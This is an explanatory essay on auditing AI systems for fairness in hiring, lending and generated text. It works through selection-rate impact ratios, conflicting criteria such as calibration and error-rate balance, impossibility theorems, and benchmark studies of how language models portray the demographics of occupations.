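Employers often answer concerns about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much protection that offers in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 528 participants with usable data online, gave each up to four hiring tasks, and included 1,526 tasks in the final analysis. In each task, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining tasks, participants therefore picked both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other.

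Without recommendations, participants choosing for high-status jobs such as construction manager favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when simulated AI recommendations backed only white candidates, and fell to 9% when the recommendations backed only the other group. Under a more moderate bias, based on how three real models had ranked résumés, the recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

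These percentages describe which group got two of the three places, so they are not selection rates, but they can be converted. If participants favour white candidates 90.4% of the time, then

- the white selection rate is (0.904 × 2 + 0.096 × 1) / 2 = 0.952;
- the other group's selection rate is (0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × 2) / 2 = 0.548;
- the impact ratio is 0.548 / 0.952 = 0.58.

The moderate bias gives an impact ratio of 0.71, which is also below four-fifths. The lowest ratio the design allows is 0.50, because at least one candidate from each group always gets an interview.

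Distrusting the software only partly protected participants from its influence. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 points when the software recommended only candidates from the other group. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

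The participants were not recruiters, and the researchers had chosen qualified candidates of similar quality, so participants had little besides the recommendation to go on. Professionals relied less on AI advice in a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with help from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, which would let through less of a model's bias than the near-copying that Wilson and colleagues saw, but they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research unit.

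Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, comparing the candidates that a recommender system proposed with those that recruiters at Jobindex viewed, clicked on and contacted. Recruiters searching on their own produced lists that were fairer by gender than the recommender's alone. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then ran their own searches produced the fairest lists.

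This result needs some caution. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in other ways. The recommender also matched CVs to job advertisements rather than generating text. Kaya works for Jobindex. Working conditions may also explain much of the contrast with the Washington experiment. Jobindex recruiters can search more than 180,000 CVs on a page that hides names, photographs and gender, while Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes and five candidates whose names they could see.

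Human review can therefore pass on a model's bias or reduce it, depending on how the employer organises the work. An auditor should calculate selection rates both for the people the software recommends and for those the recruiter chooses. Disparities at successive stages multiply. If women reach the shortlist at 0.90 times the men's rate, and shortlisted women get interviews at 0.85 times the rate of shortlisted men, the overall impact ratio is 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it.

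### Whether differences in tone and length matter

Disparate-impact law deals with jobs, loans and homes, so a software company could correctly argue that a warmer or longer summary, considered only as text, takes nothing away from anyone that the law covers. If an auditor finds that one group's summaries are 5% longer, the auditor cannot convert that figure into an impact ratio, and recruiters may not even notice the difference.

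The auditor can also test whether the text changes recruiters' decisions. The employer can show recruiters different summaries of the same résumé, assigned at random, and record whom they interview. If the interview rates differ, the wording has affected who gets an opportunity. If they do not, and the sample is large enough, the employer has good evidence that the difference in wording is harmless in that hiring process.

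Sample size is the main obstacle. If recruiters interview roughly 36% of candidates, the employer would need about 1,400 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual significance level. A language model can make that many decisions cheaply, which is why researchers use one as a stand-in for recruiters. A sensible compromise is to use a simulated manager to identify the few differences in wording that seem to matter most, then test those on real recruiters.

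Normally, only the organisation using the model can run this kind of test, because it has the recruiters and sets the cut-off. That is a reason not to apply the four-fifths rule directly to a general-purpose model. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), argue against imposing such output targets when nobody knows how people will use the model. They would instead have model suppliers disclose whom they supply, and have companies that build products on the models share information about users and personalisation and test the products in context. However, disclosure alone does not oblige anyone to fix a disparity.

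### Advice to the person affected

Advice is harder to connect to a result because its reader is also the person who may gain or lose from it. The largest study of how a chatbot treats its own users is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). ChatGPT can store a user's name, so Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues took the first messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name, one associated with another sex or race. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply would have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six models and millions of chats, and sorted about a third of the messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé.

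The researchers used a language model to compare the replies and found no significant differences between groups in qualities such as accuracy and clarity. They also used it to look for pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because replies vary between runs, they subtracted the pairs in which the stereotype was reversed. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% of pairs across a random sample of English messages. The highest rate, just over 2%, came from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, when users asked it to write a story. Training after the initial text-prediction stage had reduced these biases by a factor of roughly three to twelve.

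The results are reassuring about overt stereotypes in those models, at least for gender. For race, the language model's judgements agreed less well with those of human raters. An average over all messages can also hide a problem in a rare but important task, since few people ask about mortgages or pay. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine how the differences affected users' lives. The study had no applicants, so its stereotype rate of 0.1% is not a selection rate.

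Salary advice is easier to measure because the reply usually contains a number. An auditor could ask what starting salary a nurse with six years' experience should request in Denver, repeat the question many times under different names, and compare the median figures. The advice can legitimately vary with experience and city, but not with the name. The difference in dollars is more informative than the share of replies counted as favourable because they recommend at least the midpoint of the advertised range. No employer uses that cut-off, and moving it could change the result.

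Even a clear difference in the dollar amounts a model advises would not show a difference in pay, because users may ignore the advice or lose an offer by following it. To measure the effect on pay, researchers would have to give job seekers different advice at random and find out what they were eventually paid.

An employer with a chatbot on its careers page can more simply treat a completed application as the favourable result and everyone who asked the chatbot about a vacancy as the pool. It can record both. But employers usually learn applicants' race and sex from the application form, so this information will be scarcest for the people the chatbot discouraged from applying.

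## Choosing a fairness criterion when outcomes can be observed

Once a lender knows which borrowers repaid, or an employer knows which recruits did the job well, an auditor can go beyond selection rates and check whether a system's judgements were equally good for each group. But "equally good" has several definitions, and a system can rarely meet them all.

Suppose a lender asks a language model to score each applicant's chance of repaying from 0 to 1, and approves everyone above a cut-off. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay. A false positive is an approved applicant who defaults, and a false negative is a declined applicant who would have repaid. Auditors commonly use three criteria:

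- Equal selection rates: the lender approves the same share of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.
- Error-rate balance: the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan) and the false negative rate (the share of would-be repayers who do not) are the same in every group.
- Calibration within groups: people given the same score repay at the same rate in every group. If 70% of the men who score 0.7 repay, so do 70% of the women.

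Error-rate balance is the hardest to check, because a lender never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid. The lender can estimate this from their record with other lenders, or by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. Calibration is easier to check, but only for scores above the cut-off.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these findings were compatible. Because 51% of Black defendants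 and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a high-risk label that was equally accurate for both groups made unequal error rates unavoidable.

Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. The identity follows from counting the group's N applicants. The lender approves N × p × (1−FNR) applicants who will repay and, for each of them, (1−PPV)/PPV who will default. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by N × (1−p), the number of applicants who would default, gives the false positive rate.

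Suppose the language model's PPV is 0.8 and its FNR is 0.2 for two groups, with base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The false positive rates are then

- group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20;
- group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086.

If the lender equalises the false positive rates, something else must differ between the groups. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 applicants in each group.

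| | Approved | Approved applicants who repay | Would-be repayers declined | Would-be defaulters approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 80% | 20% | 20% | |
| Group B, matching A's PPV and FNR | 300 | 80% | 20% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
| Group B, matching both of A's error rates | 380 | 63% | 20% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Group B, matching A's selection rate (best case) | 500 | 60% | 0% | 29% | 1.00 |

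The lender fails the four-fifths rule even when it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. If it approves 500 people in group B, at least 200 will default, because only 300 people in the group would repay.

The harm from an error also depends on the decision. A false positive in COMPAS could lead a judge to detain a defendant, while a false positive in lending gives someone a loan they will fail to repay. Loan applicants are usually harmed more by a false negative, which denies them a loan they would have repaid. If the lender kept the PPV at 0.8 and cut group A's false positive rate to group B's 0.086, it would have to reject about 66% of the group A applicants who would have repaid.

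Equal PPV is not quite the same as calibration. A calibrated score can produce different PPVs at the same cut-off if one group's approved applicants score further above it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 70% of applicants who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. Two further conditions require that would-be repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that would-be defaulters do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

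A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Let would-be repayers average y in both groups and would-be defaulters average x. Then

- group A: 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5;
- group B: 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the model must give every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other solutions would work. Chouldechova's identity also produces no conflict when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Under the identity, a lender that never approves a defaulter can also have equal error rates, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

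Equal selection rates also conflict with the other two criteria. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that when base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups cannot be calibrated in both. Such a score can have balanced errors only if it carries no information about who will repay.

### Which criterion fits a lending decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a criterion based on how people will use the score. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

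Under American disparate-impact law, the lender in the example could try to justify an impact ratio of 0.60 by showing that its approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. This evidence would be relevant but not conclusive, because a calibrated score can still be imprecise. Suppose groups A and B live in different postcodes, and the lender gives everyone their postcode's average repayment rate as a score. The score is perfectly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.4 excludes all of group B, including the 300 people who would repay. An auditor should also look for a less discriminatory alternative, in this case a more precise score that could identify those 300 people.

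A lender could also equalize one error rate across groups by giving each group its own cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates this with 20,000 people in two equal groups, again with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. But an American lender that set cut-offs by race would be committing disparate treatment.

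Real repayment records show how much the choice of criterion can matter. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 using a conventional machine-learning model. It compares profits across groups, because loans to each group should be about equally profitable if the lender prices risk accurately. Default rates would be a worse test, because even if the lender applies the same risk limit to everyone, approved borrowers in one group may fall further below that limit than those in another and so default less often.

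Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers therefore probably paid less interest than their risk warranted, and women probably paid more.

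Adding race and gender to the model fixed the calibration, but a lender may not lawfully use either. The corrected model would have approved 3 percentage points fewer Black applicants and 1.5 points more women, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would have called it less fair to Black applicants. The study's main limits are that Coots and colleagues had to infer race from names and addresses, and that profits on completed loans provide no information about people whom the platform wrongly turned away.

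### How accuracy limits the total unfairness

The theorems establish that some criterion must fail, but a lender also needs to know by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an equation for this. It assumes that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that 70% of all applicants who score 0.7 repay, although the rate may differ between groups. For a yes-or-no outcome,

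imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × D

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score. Both are calculated as weighted sums of these gaps, with most weight on outcomes or scores that are common and shared by both groups. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. D is group A's share of all repayers minus its share of all defaulters.

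The derivation uses covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Y is the outcome, Z is the score and G is membership of group A.

1. Split the covariance of Y and G into a part that remains among people with the same score and a part that the score explains. The remaining part is the miscalibration. Under global calibration, the explained part equals the covariance of Z and G.
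2. Split the covariance of Z and G in the same way, this time by outcome. The part that remains among people with the same outcome is the imbalance.
3. Combine the two results. Imbalance plus miscalibration equals the covariance between group A's share at each outcome and the average prediction error there. When the outcome has only two values, this simplifies to the mean squared error times D.

In the lending example, group A accounts for 500 of the 800 repayers (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 defaulters (41.7%), so D is about 0.208. With a mean squared error of 0.20, the total is 0.20 × 0.208 ≈ 0.042. Halving the error to 0.10 halves the total to about 0.021. Predicting the overall base rate of 0.4 for everyone would produce an error of 0.24, so a model with an error of 0.20 is weak.

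These totals are easier to interpret as gaps in scores. Suppose the score is calibrated within each group, so all the unfairness is imbalance, and the imbalance is the same for repayers and defaulters. With an error of 0.20, people in group A would score about 17 points higher on a scale of 100 than people in group B with the same outcome. With an error of 0.10, the gap would be about 9 points.

Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness support each other holds for the total of the fairness violations, but not for each violation. Violations can be positive or negative, so a large gap in one group's favour can cancel a gap in the other's, and the total can shrink while a particular gap grows. They also tested standard fairness tools on the COMPAS data and found that methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another. These methods also made the model less accurate,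 which increased the total.

Global calibration is a substantial assumption. Developers often achieve it by adjusting scores after training, and the adjustment may stop working when the mix of applicants changes. The simple link with accuracy also depends on a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a lender predicts what fraction of a loan a borrower will repay, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The model can only separate fractions above a half from those below it, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. Group A makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to repayment. The score is then calibrated within groups and perfectly balanced, even though its predictions are imprecise and the groups repay different amounts on average.

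The conflict returns if a group's share of borrowers moves in only one direction as repayment increases, and if average predictions change no faster than the outcomes they predict. The example breaks the second condition because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point.

### Whether the theorems apply to language models

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies however a score is produced, including by human judgement. A language model that scores loan applications is therefore subject to the same conflict as an ordinary credit score. A more capable model may reduce the violations, but it will not predict repayment perfectly, because some borrowers default after a redundancy or illness that nobody could have foreseen from the application.

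If the model only writes a summary for a loan officer, the theorems apply to the officer's decisions. They don't apply to a picture of an invented lawyer, because no outcome could make the picture right or wrong. They apply to career advice only if the auditor can identify a prediction in it, such as the chance of getting a particular job, and later check it against the outcome.

When a model does give scores, an audit can check whether they mean the same thing for each group. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 models on American census records in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. In the main task, a model received ten facts about a person, including race, and estimated the chance that they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers sorted the scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each band with the share of people who actually earned that much.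 The average difference, weighted by the number of people in each band, is the calibration error.

Most of the models ranked people by income well but estimated probabilities poorly. Calibration also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the estimate. GPT-4o mini's calibration error was 0.24 when they took its score from the probabilities it assigned to two multiple-choice answers, but 0.05 when they asked it to state a probability as a number. A conventional model trained on 1.5 million census records had an error of almost zero. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found good ranking but poor calibration across a wider set of tasks.

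Cruz and colleagues then compared racial groups. In the two worst cases, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, Black people scored on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. With Mixtral's gap and a cut-off of 0.60, an Asian applicant who scored 0.70 would pass, while a Black applicant with the same true chance would score about 0.53 and fail. The gaps were less striking in the other models, and some models that had not been trained to follow instructions favoured Black people.

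These models are several generations old, and they predicted income rather than loan repayment. The prompts also stated each person's race, which a lender would leave out. Still, the results show that calibration by group can vary greatly between models that rank people about equally well, so a lender cannot infer it from a model's general accuracy.

*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) tested calibration by gender on a language task. It compared six models' confidence in choosing gendered pronouns with human judgements of bias, and found that Gemma-2 was the worst calibrated. But a model that is overconfident about whether "she" refers to the doctor or the nurse may still predict women's loan repayments well. A lender would need to test the model's scores against its own repayment records, using the same prompt and model version that it uses for real applicants.

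*KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing method for clinical risk models, points out that the precision of a comparison of true positive rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group. If a lender has 100 applicants from group B and 30 of them would repay, a false negative rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The choice of score bands can also distort the calibration error, so *KAISEN* calculates it both with bands of equal width and with bands containing equal numbers of people. It also reports the largest error in any band, since an average can hide a range of scores where the model is badly wrong.

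### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair in every use

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes further than the impossibility theorems, arguing that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy even one demanding fairness criterion across all its uses. One reason it gives is that developers cannot keep information about race or sex out of such a model, because the training text is full of it and models can infer both from a person's writing.

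The main argument against certifying a general-purpose model as fair is that it has many uses. Criteria such as calibration and error-rate balance are defined for a particular population, and a general-purpose model has no single population. Different uses also call for different treatment of the same information. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing information about sex from the model to protect loan applicants could harm patients. A developer also cannot certify each component separately, because two systems that are fair on their own can be unfair in combination.

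A score calibrated for applicants in a prosperous city will probably be too optimistic in a town where the main employer has just closed, and no single score can be right for both. But a language model can take context from the prompt. Cruz and colleagues stated in their prompts that each record came from a 2018 survey of American residents, and a lender could describe its own applicants in the same way. To stop sex from affecting loan scores, the lender can leave it out of the application and test whether scores still differ between men and women with the same repayment record. The developer doesn't have to delete what the model has learned about sex.

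Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how far a model could satisfy a criterion in practice. They recommend evaluations tied to particular uses, and a criterion is easier to meet for a single use. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a way to adjust the predictions of a closed model (one whose internal workings are not public) to meet a chosen group criterion on one classification task. Some of these adjustments depend on the applicant's group, so a lender could not lawfully use them.

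Their argument is therefore a good reason to reject a developer's claim that its model is fair in general, but a weaker reason to think that a particular bank or employer cannot use the model fairly.

### What a list of criteria can certify

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that passing any finite list of criteria cannot certify that a model is fair in the sense they use, so an auditor cannot avoid choosing between criteria by testing many of them. Their theorem covers criteria that compare the average of some quantity in two groups. For equal selection rates, for example, the quantity is 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 otherwise. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that meets every criterion on a finite list always fails some other criterion, even when the base rates are equal.

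In their geometric proof, Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model meets a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to that criterion's direction. When a model meets every criterion on the list, the arrow still has some length, so a new criterion that points along the arrow will detect the difference.

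The theorem's practical importance depends on what the new test measures, which may have nothing to do with the model's decisions. If applicants in one group have worked for their employers a little longer on average, a lender that approves everyone will still fail a test that compares job tenure. Most people would not call that lender unfair, and disparate-impact law would not treat the difference in tenure as a disparity in selection.

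The result is more useful when applied to scores. A lender whose approval rates match across groups at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 may still have a gap at 0.6, and if the score is continuous, checking a finite number of cut-offs cannot rule out a gap at another. But if the model gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, nine cut-offs cover every possibility.

Longer lists still help. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the largest difference a list can miss shrinks as the auditor adds well-chosen tests. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two tests.

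### Whether approximate fairness is good enough

No real audit requires exact equality, and the four-fifths rule allows a considerable gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that the impossibility theorems therefore matter less in practice than in theory. It cites Bell and colleagues (2023), who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that approximately met several supposedly incompatible criteria at once when they allowed a small disparity.

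Anthis and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that real systems cannot meet such criteria together "even to an approximation". Kleinberg and colleagues' second theorem may support this claim less than it seems to. It establishes that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must predict almost perfectly or be applied to groups with almost equal base rates, but "nearly" and "almost" can cover a wide range of cases. Elzayn and Goldin's identity can be used to quantify those cases.

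Suppose the base rates are 0.45 and 0.40 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, and the mean squared error is still 0.20. If the score is calibrated within groups and the gap between the groups' average scores is the same for repayers as for defaulters, that gap is about 4 points, compared with 17 before. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 5 points would pass this lender and fail the earlier one. To pass, the earlier lender would have to reduce its error from 0.20 to below 0.06, which is probably unrealistic for predicting loan repayment. Approximate fairness is therefore often feasible when base rates are close, but much harder when they are far apart.

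Matsui Smola and Smola derive a similar limit for equal selection rates. If a lender's error rates are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example with equal error rates, the gap is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, because the lender approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B. To halve the gap while keeping error rates equal across groups, the lender would have to use a rule that is half as good at telling repayers from defaulters.

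Dai and Xiao also recommend keeping several conflicting measures, because each reflects a different view of fairness and a developer who optimises only one may neglect the others. Reporting all of them is good practice, but the lender still has to choose whether to approve 300, 380 or 500 people from group B. That choice depends on which errors matter most and how large a gap is acceptable. The lender should decide both before seeing the results, because with several criteria to choose from it could probably find one that its existing model already meets.

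## Choosing a comparison when there is no applicant and no correct answer

An auditor can count the women in a thousand stories a model writes about chief executives, but has to find a figure to compare that count with. The stories involve no decision about a real person, and no later event can show that the model gave a character the wrong sex. A lender, by contrast, can eventually check its decisions against whether borrowers repaid.

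Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, call this the missing-target problem. They asked six language models to create a US chief executive, 30 times each, and classed between 77% and 100% of the characters as women, depending on the model. An auditor could compare those results with women's share of actual US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) or an equal split between the sexes (50.0%), or could decide that no particular share is correct.

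Chance is unlikely to explain the result. A model that chose men and women with equal probability would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 7, the smallest imbalance among the six models, about once in 190 attempts. The pattern also extends beyond chief executives. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters in stories by ten models. Women were the characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of 106 occupations, and men were for five.

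All three figures for chief executives are below 77%, so every model overrepresented women whichever figure is used, and only the size of the gap changes. In other jobs, the choice of figure can also determine whether women appear overrepresented or underrepresented. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses 2023 labour statistics in which about 15% of US engineers are women. If 30% of a model's engineers were women, that would be twice their share of the engineering workforce but far below their share of the population.

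### Why the usual measures are undefined

The prompt names only a job and a country, and the character's sex first appears in the model's answer. Because there are no applicants, counting the female characters gives their share of the output, not a selection rate.

Error-rate balance and calibration within groups are also undefined, because there is no outcome to check against. No single story is an error, so an auditor can evaluate only the pattern across many stories. Zheng and colleagues find that none of the thirteen fairness criteria they examine provides a target share. One criterion forbids using sex as an input. A model that wrote only about women would meet this criterion, because the prompt never mentions sex.

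Some image-generation tasks do have a correct answer. If someone uploads a blurred photograph and asks for a sharp version, the output should show a person of the same group as the person in the photograph. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) defines two standards for this. One requires the model to preserve group membership equally often for every group. The other requires that, for a given blurred image, each group appears in the outputs as often as the person in the image is likely to belong to it. The paper shows that the two standards are in general incompatible.

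### Why one set of characters cannot satisfy every comparison

Let q be the share of women among a model's invented chief executives. Its distance from the workforce figure is |q − 0.33| and its distance from equal shares is |q − 0.50|. Whatever q is,

|q − 0.33| + |q − 0.50| ≥ 0.17.

If women hold 33% of the posts in a job, a model that matches either the workforce or equal shares misses the other standard by 17 percentage points. A compromise at 41.5% misses both by 8.5 points. For engineers, a model's distances from the two standards add up to at least 35 points. A model can meet both standards only for a job in which women hold half the posts.

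This resembles the conflict between fairness criteria in lending. In both cases, groups differ in the world, one standard requires the output to reflect the difference, another requires the output to ignore it, and the conflict disappears when the groups are alike. But the classical impossibility theorems concern predictions about real people, and a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would avoid the conflict. Greater accuracy can't help a generative model in the same way, because the same output can't match both a 33% target and a 50% target. The model can instead follow one target when a user wants a realistic sample of today's chief executives and another when a user wants a children's story.

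Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove a related trade-off for questions with a fixed list of answers, such as which of four racial groups has the highest unemployment rate. They measure accuracy as the share of correct answers, a. They measure diversity as entropy, which here is 1 if the model picks every option equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. With k options, the entropy score cannot exceed

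−(1−a) log_k((1−a)/(k−1)) − a log_k(a).

With four options, a model that is right 70% of the time can score at most about 0.68 for diversity, and a model that is always right scores 0. This limit applies only when both scores come from the same questions. Huang and colleagues want accuracy on questions about national statistics and diversity on questions about individuals, such as which of four shoppers a guard should least suspect of stealing. A model can do well on both by treating the two kinds of question differently.

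### Four commitments and a bridge

Zheng and colleagues argue that an auditor must make four choices before any share can serve as a target:

1. State what the model is distributing, for what use, and what counts as one output. In their case, the model distributes the chance of being portrayed in a role. The use is ordinary writing about the present-day world, and each main character counts once.
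2. State whose representation matters, and defend the choice. They choose residents of the country in the prompt, because the prompt sets the character in that society. They do not accept current jobholders by default, because that would commit the audit to reproducing the results of unequal schooling, promotion and discrimination.
3. Decide how much weight each person or category gets. Equal weight for every resident leads to population shares, while equal weight for every category leads to equal shares.
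4. Choose the data and categories that turn the rule into numbers.

These choices produce a target, but calling a model unfair requires two more premises. One is that a model is less fair the further the mix of its characters is from the best-justified target, which someone who cares mainly that no group disappears could reject. The other is that the measured score is a good enough estimate of that distance. The estimate could be wrong because the number of stories is limited, the population data are imperfect, or the auditor may have overlooked a better target, and generating more stories addresses only the limited sample.

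The second commitment is the easiest to dispute. Residents include children, who are too young to run companies, and a target based on people who could plausibly hold the job would also be reasonable. Zheng and colleagues accept that such a target is defensible, and that borders and migration have shaped the resident population much as discrimination has shaped the workforce. They answer that living in a country does not depend on having obtained the job.

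### What AP-Bench found

Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench on this reasoning. It contains 51,840 stories and character sketches by six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model wrote 8,640 of them, 30 for each combination of 12 countries, six jobs, two formats and two kinds of prompt. One kind of prompt did not mention demographics. The other told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any answers. The main results come from the second kind, because models rarely mentioned race, religion or orientation unless told to.

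The benchmark uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of two distributions' average minus the average of their entropies. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A model that portrayed every US chief executive as a woman would score 0.31 against the resident population and 0.46 against the present workforce.

The six models' scores against the resident population, averaged over race, religion and sexual orientation, ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. If the models had matched the population exactly, random variation would rarely have produced a score above 0.033.

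Sexual orientation contributes most to these averages. The models scored 0.776 to 0.933 on orientation, compared with 0.380 to 0.599 on race and 0.231 to 0.344 on religion. At least 94% of people in the surveys that supplied the targets were heterosexual, so scores this high mean that most of the characters were not heterosexual. The prompt may partly explain this, since telling a model to state a character's orientation could make an uncommon one more likely. In a separate experiment, asking for one trait instead of four also changed the answers, most of all for religion in Qwen3.7-Max, where the two sets of answers differed by 0.449. The headline scores therefore measure what models write when told to specify these traits, which may differ from what they write in ordinary stories.

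Zheng and colleagues then kept the same stories but replaced the population shares with equal shares for every category. Scores for individual combinations of country, job and format changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. The models' overall scores fell by 0.04 to 0.07, because many of the rises and falls cancelled out. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted combinations switched between passing and failing.

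### The case for each comparison

Sex hides much of the difference between population shares and equal shares, because women are about half of the population. Religion makes it obvious.

| Comparison | Women among US chief executives | Women among US engineers | Hindus among characters in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present workforce | 33.0% | 15% | Depends on the job |
| Resident population | 49.8% | 49.8% | 79.4% |
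| Equal categories | 50.0% | 50.0% | 14.3% |

Matching the present workforce makes most sense when the user wants to see the workforce as it is, for instance in a simulation of the labour market. The match is also easy to check against official statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues compared these statistics with more than 1.5 million workers generated by four models across 41 US occupations. On average, the generated share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high.

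The models' characters also varied far less than real workers do. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium made every character the same sex. A model could match the sex ratio of the overall workforce by making every nurse a woman and every truck driver a man, so an auditor has to compare each occupation separately.

Van der Linden and colleagues treat the workforce figures as a description, not an ideal, because past inequality helped to produce them. Departures from the figures can also be hard to judge. Only 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models portrayed most chefs as women. That misrepresents restaurant kitchens, but it might encourage some girls to consider the job.

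Matching the resident population gives everyone an equal claim to appear in a story, whatever jobs people like them now hold. This suits general fiction better than it suits a textbook picture of a typical hospital. Small groups would still appear rarely. Muslims are 1.2% of US residents, so a model that matched the population would write about a Muslim character once in every 84 stories. People can also disagree about which population to match. For search results, Anthis and colleagues mention the alternative of weighting towards the sex ratio among chief executives where the user lives.

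Equal shares make small groups visible, but the size of each share depends on which categories the source uses. The US source in AP-Bench lists seven religious categories, so one character in seven would be Jewish. The source for England and Wales lists Sikhs separately, which makes eight categories and reduces the Jewish share to one in eight.

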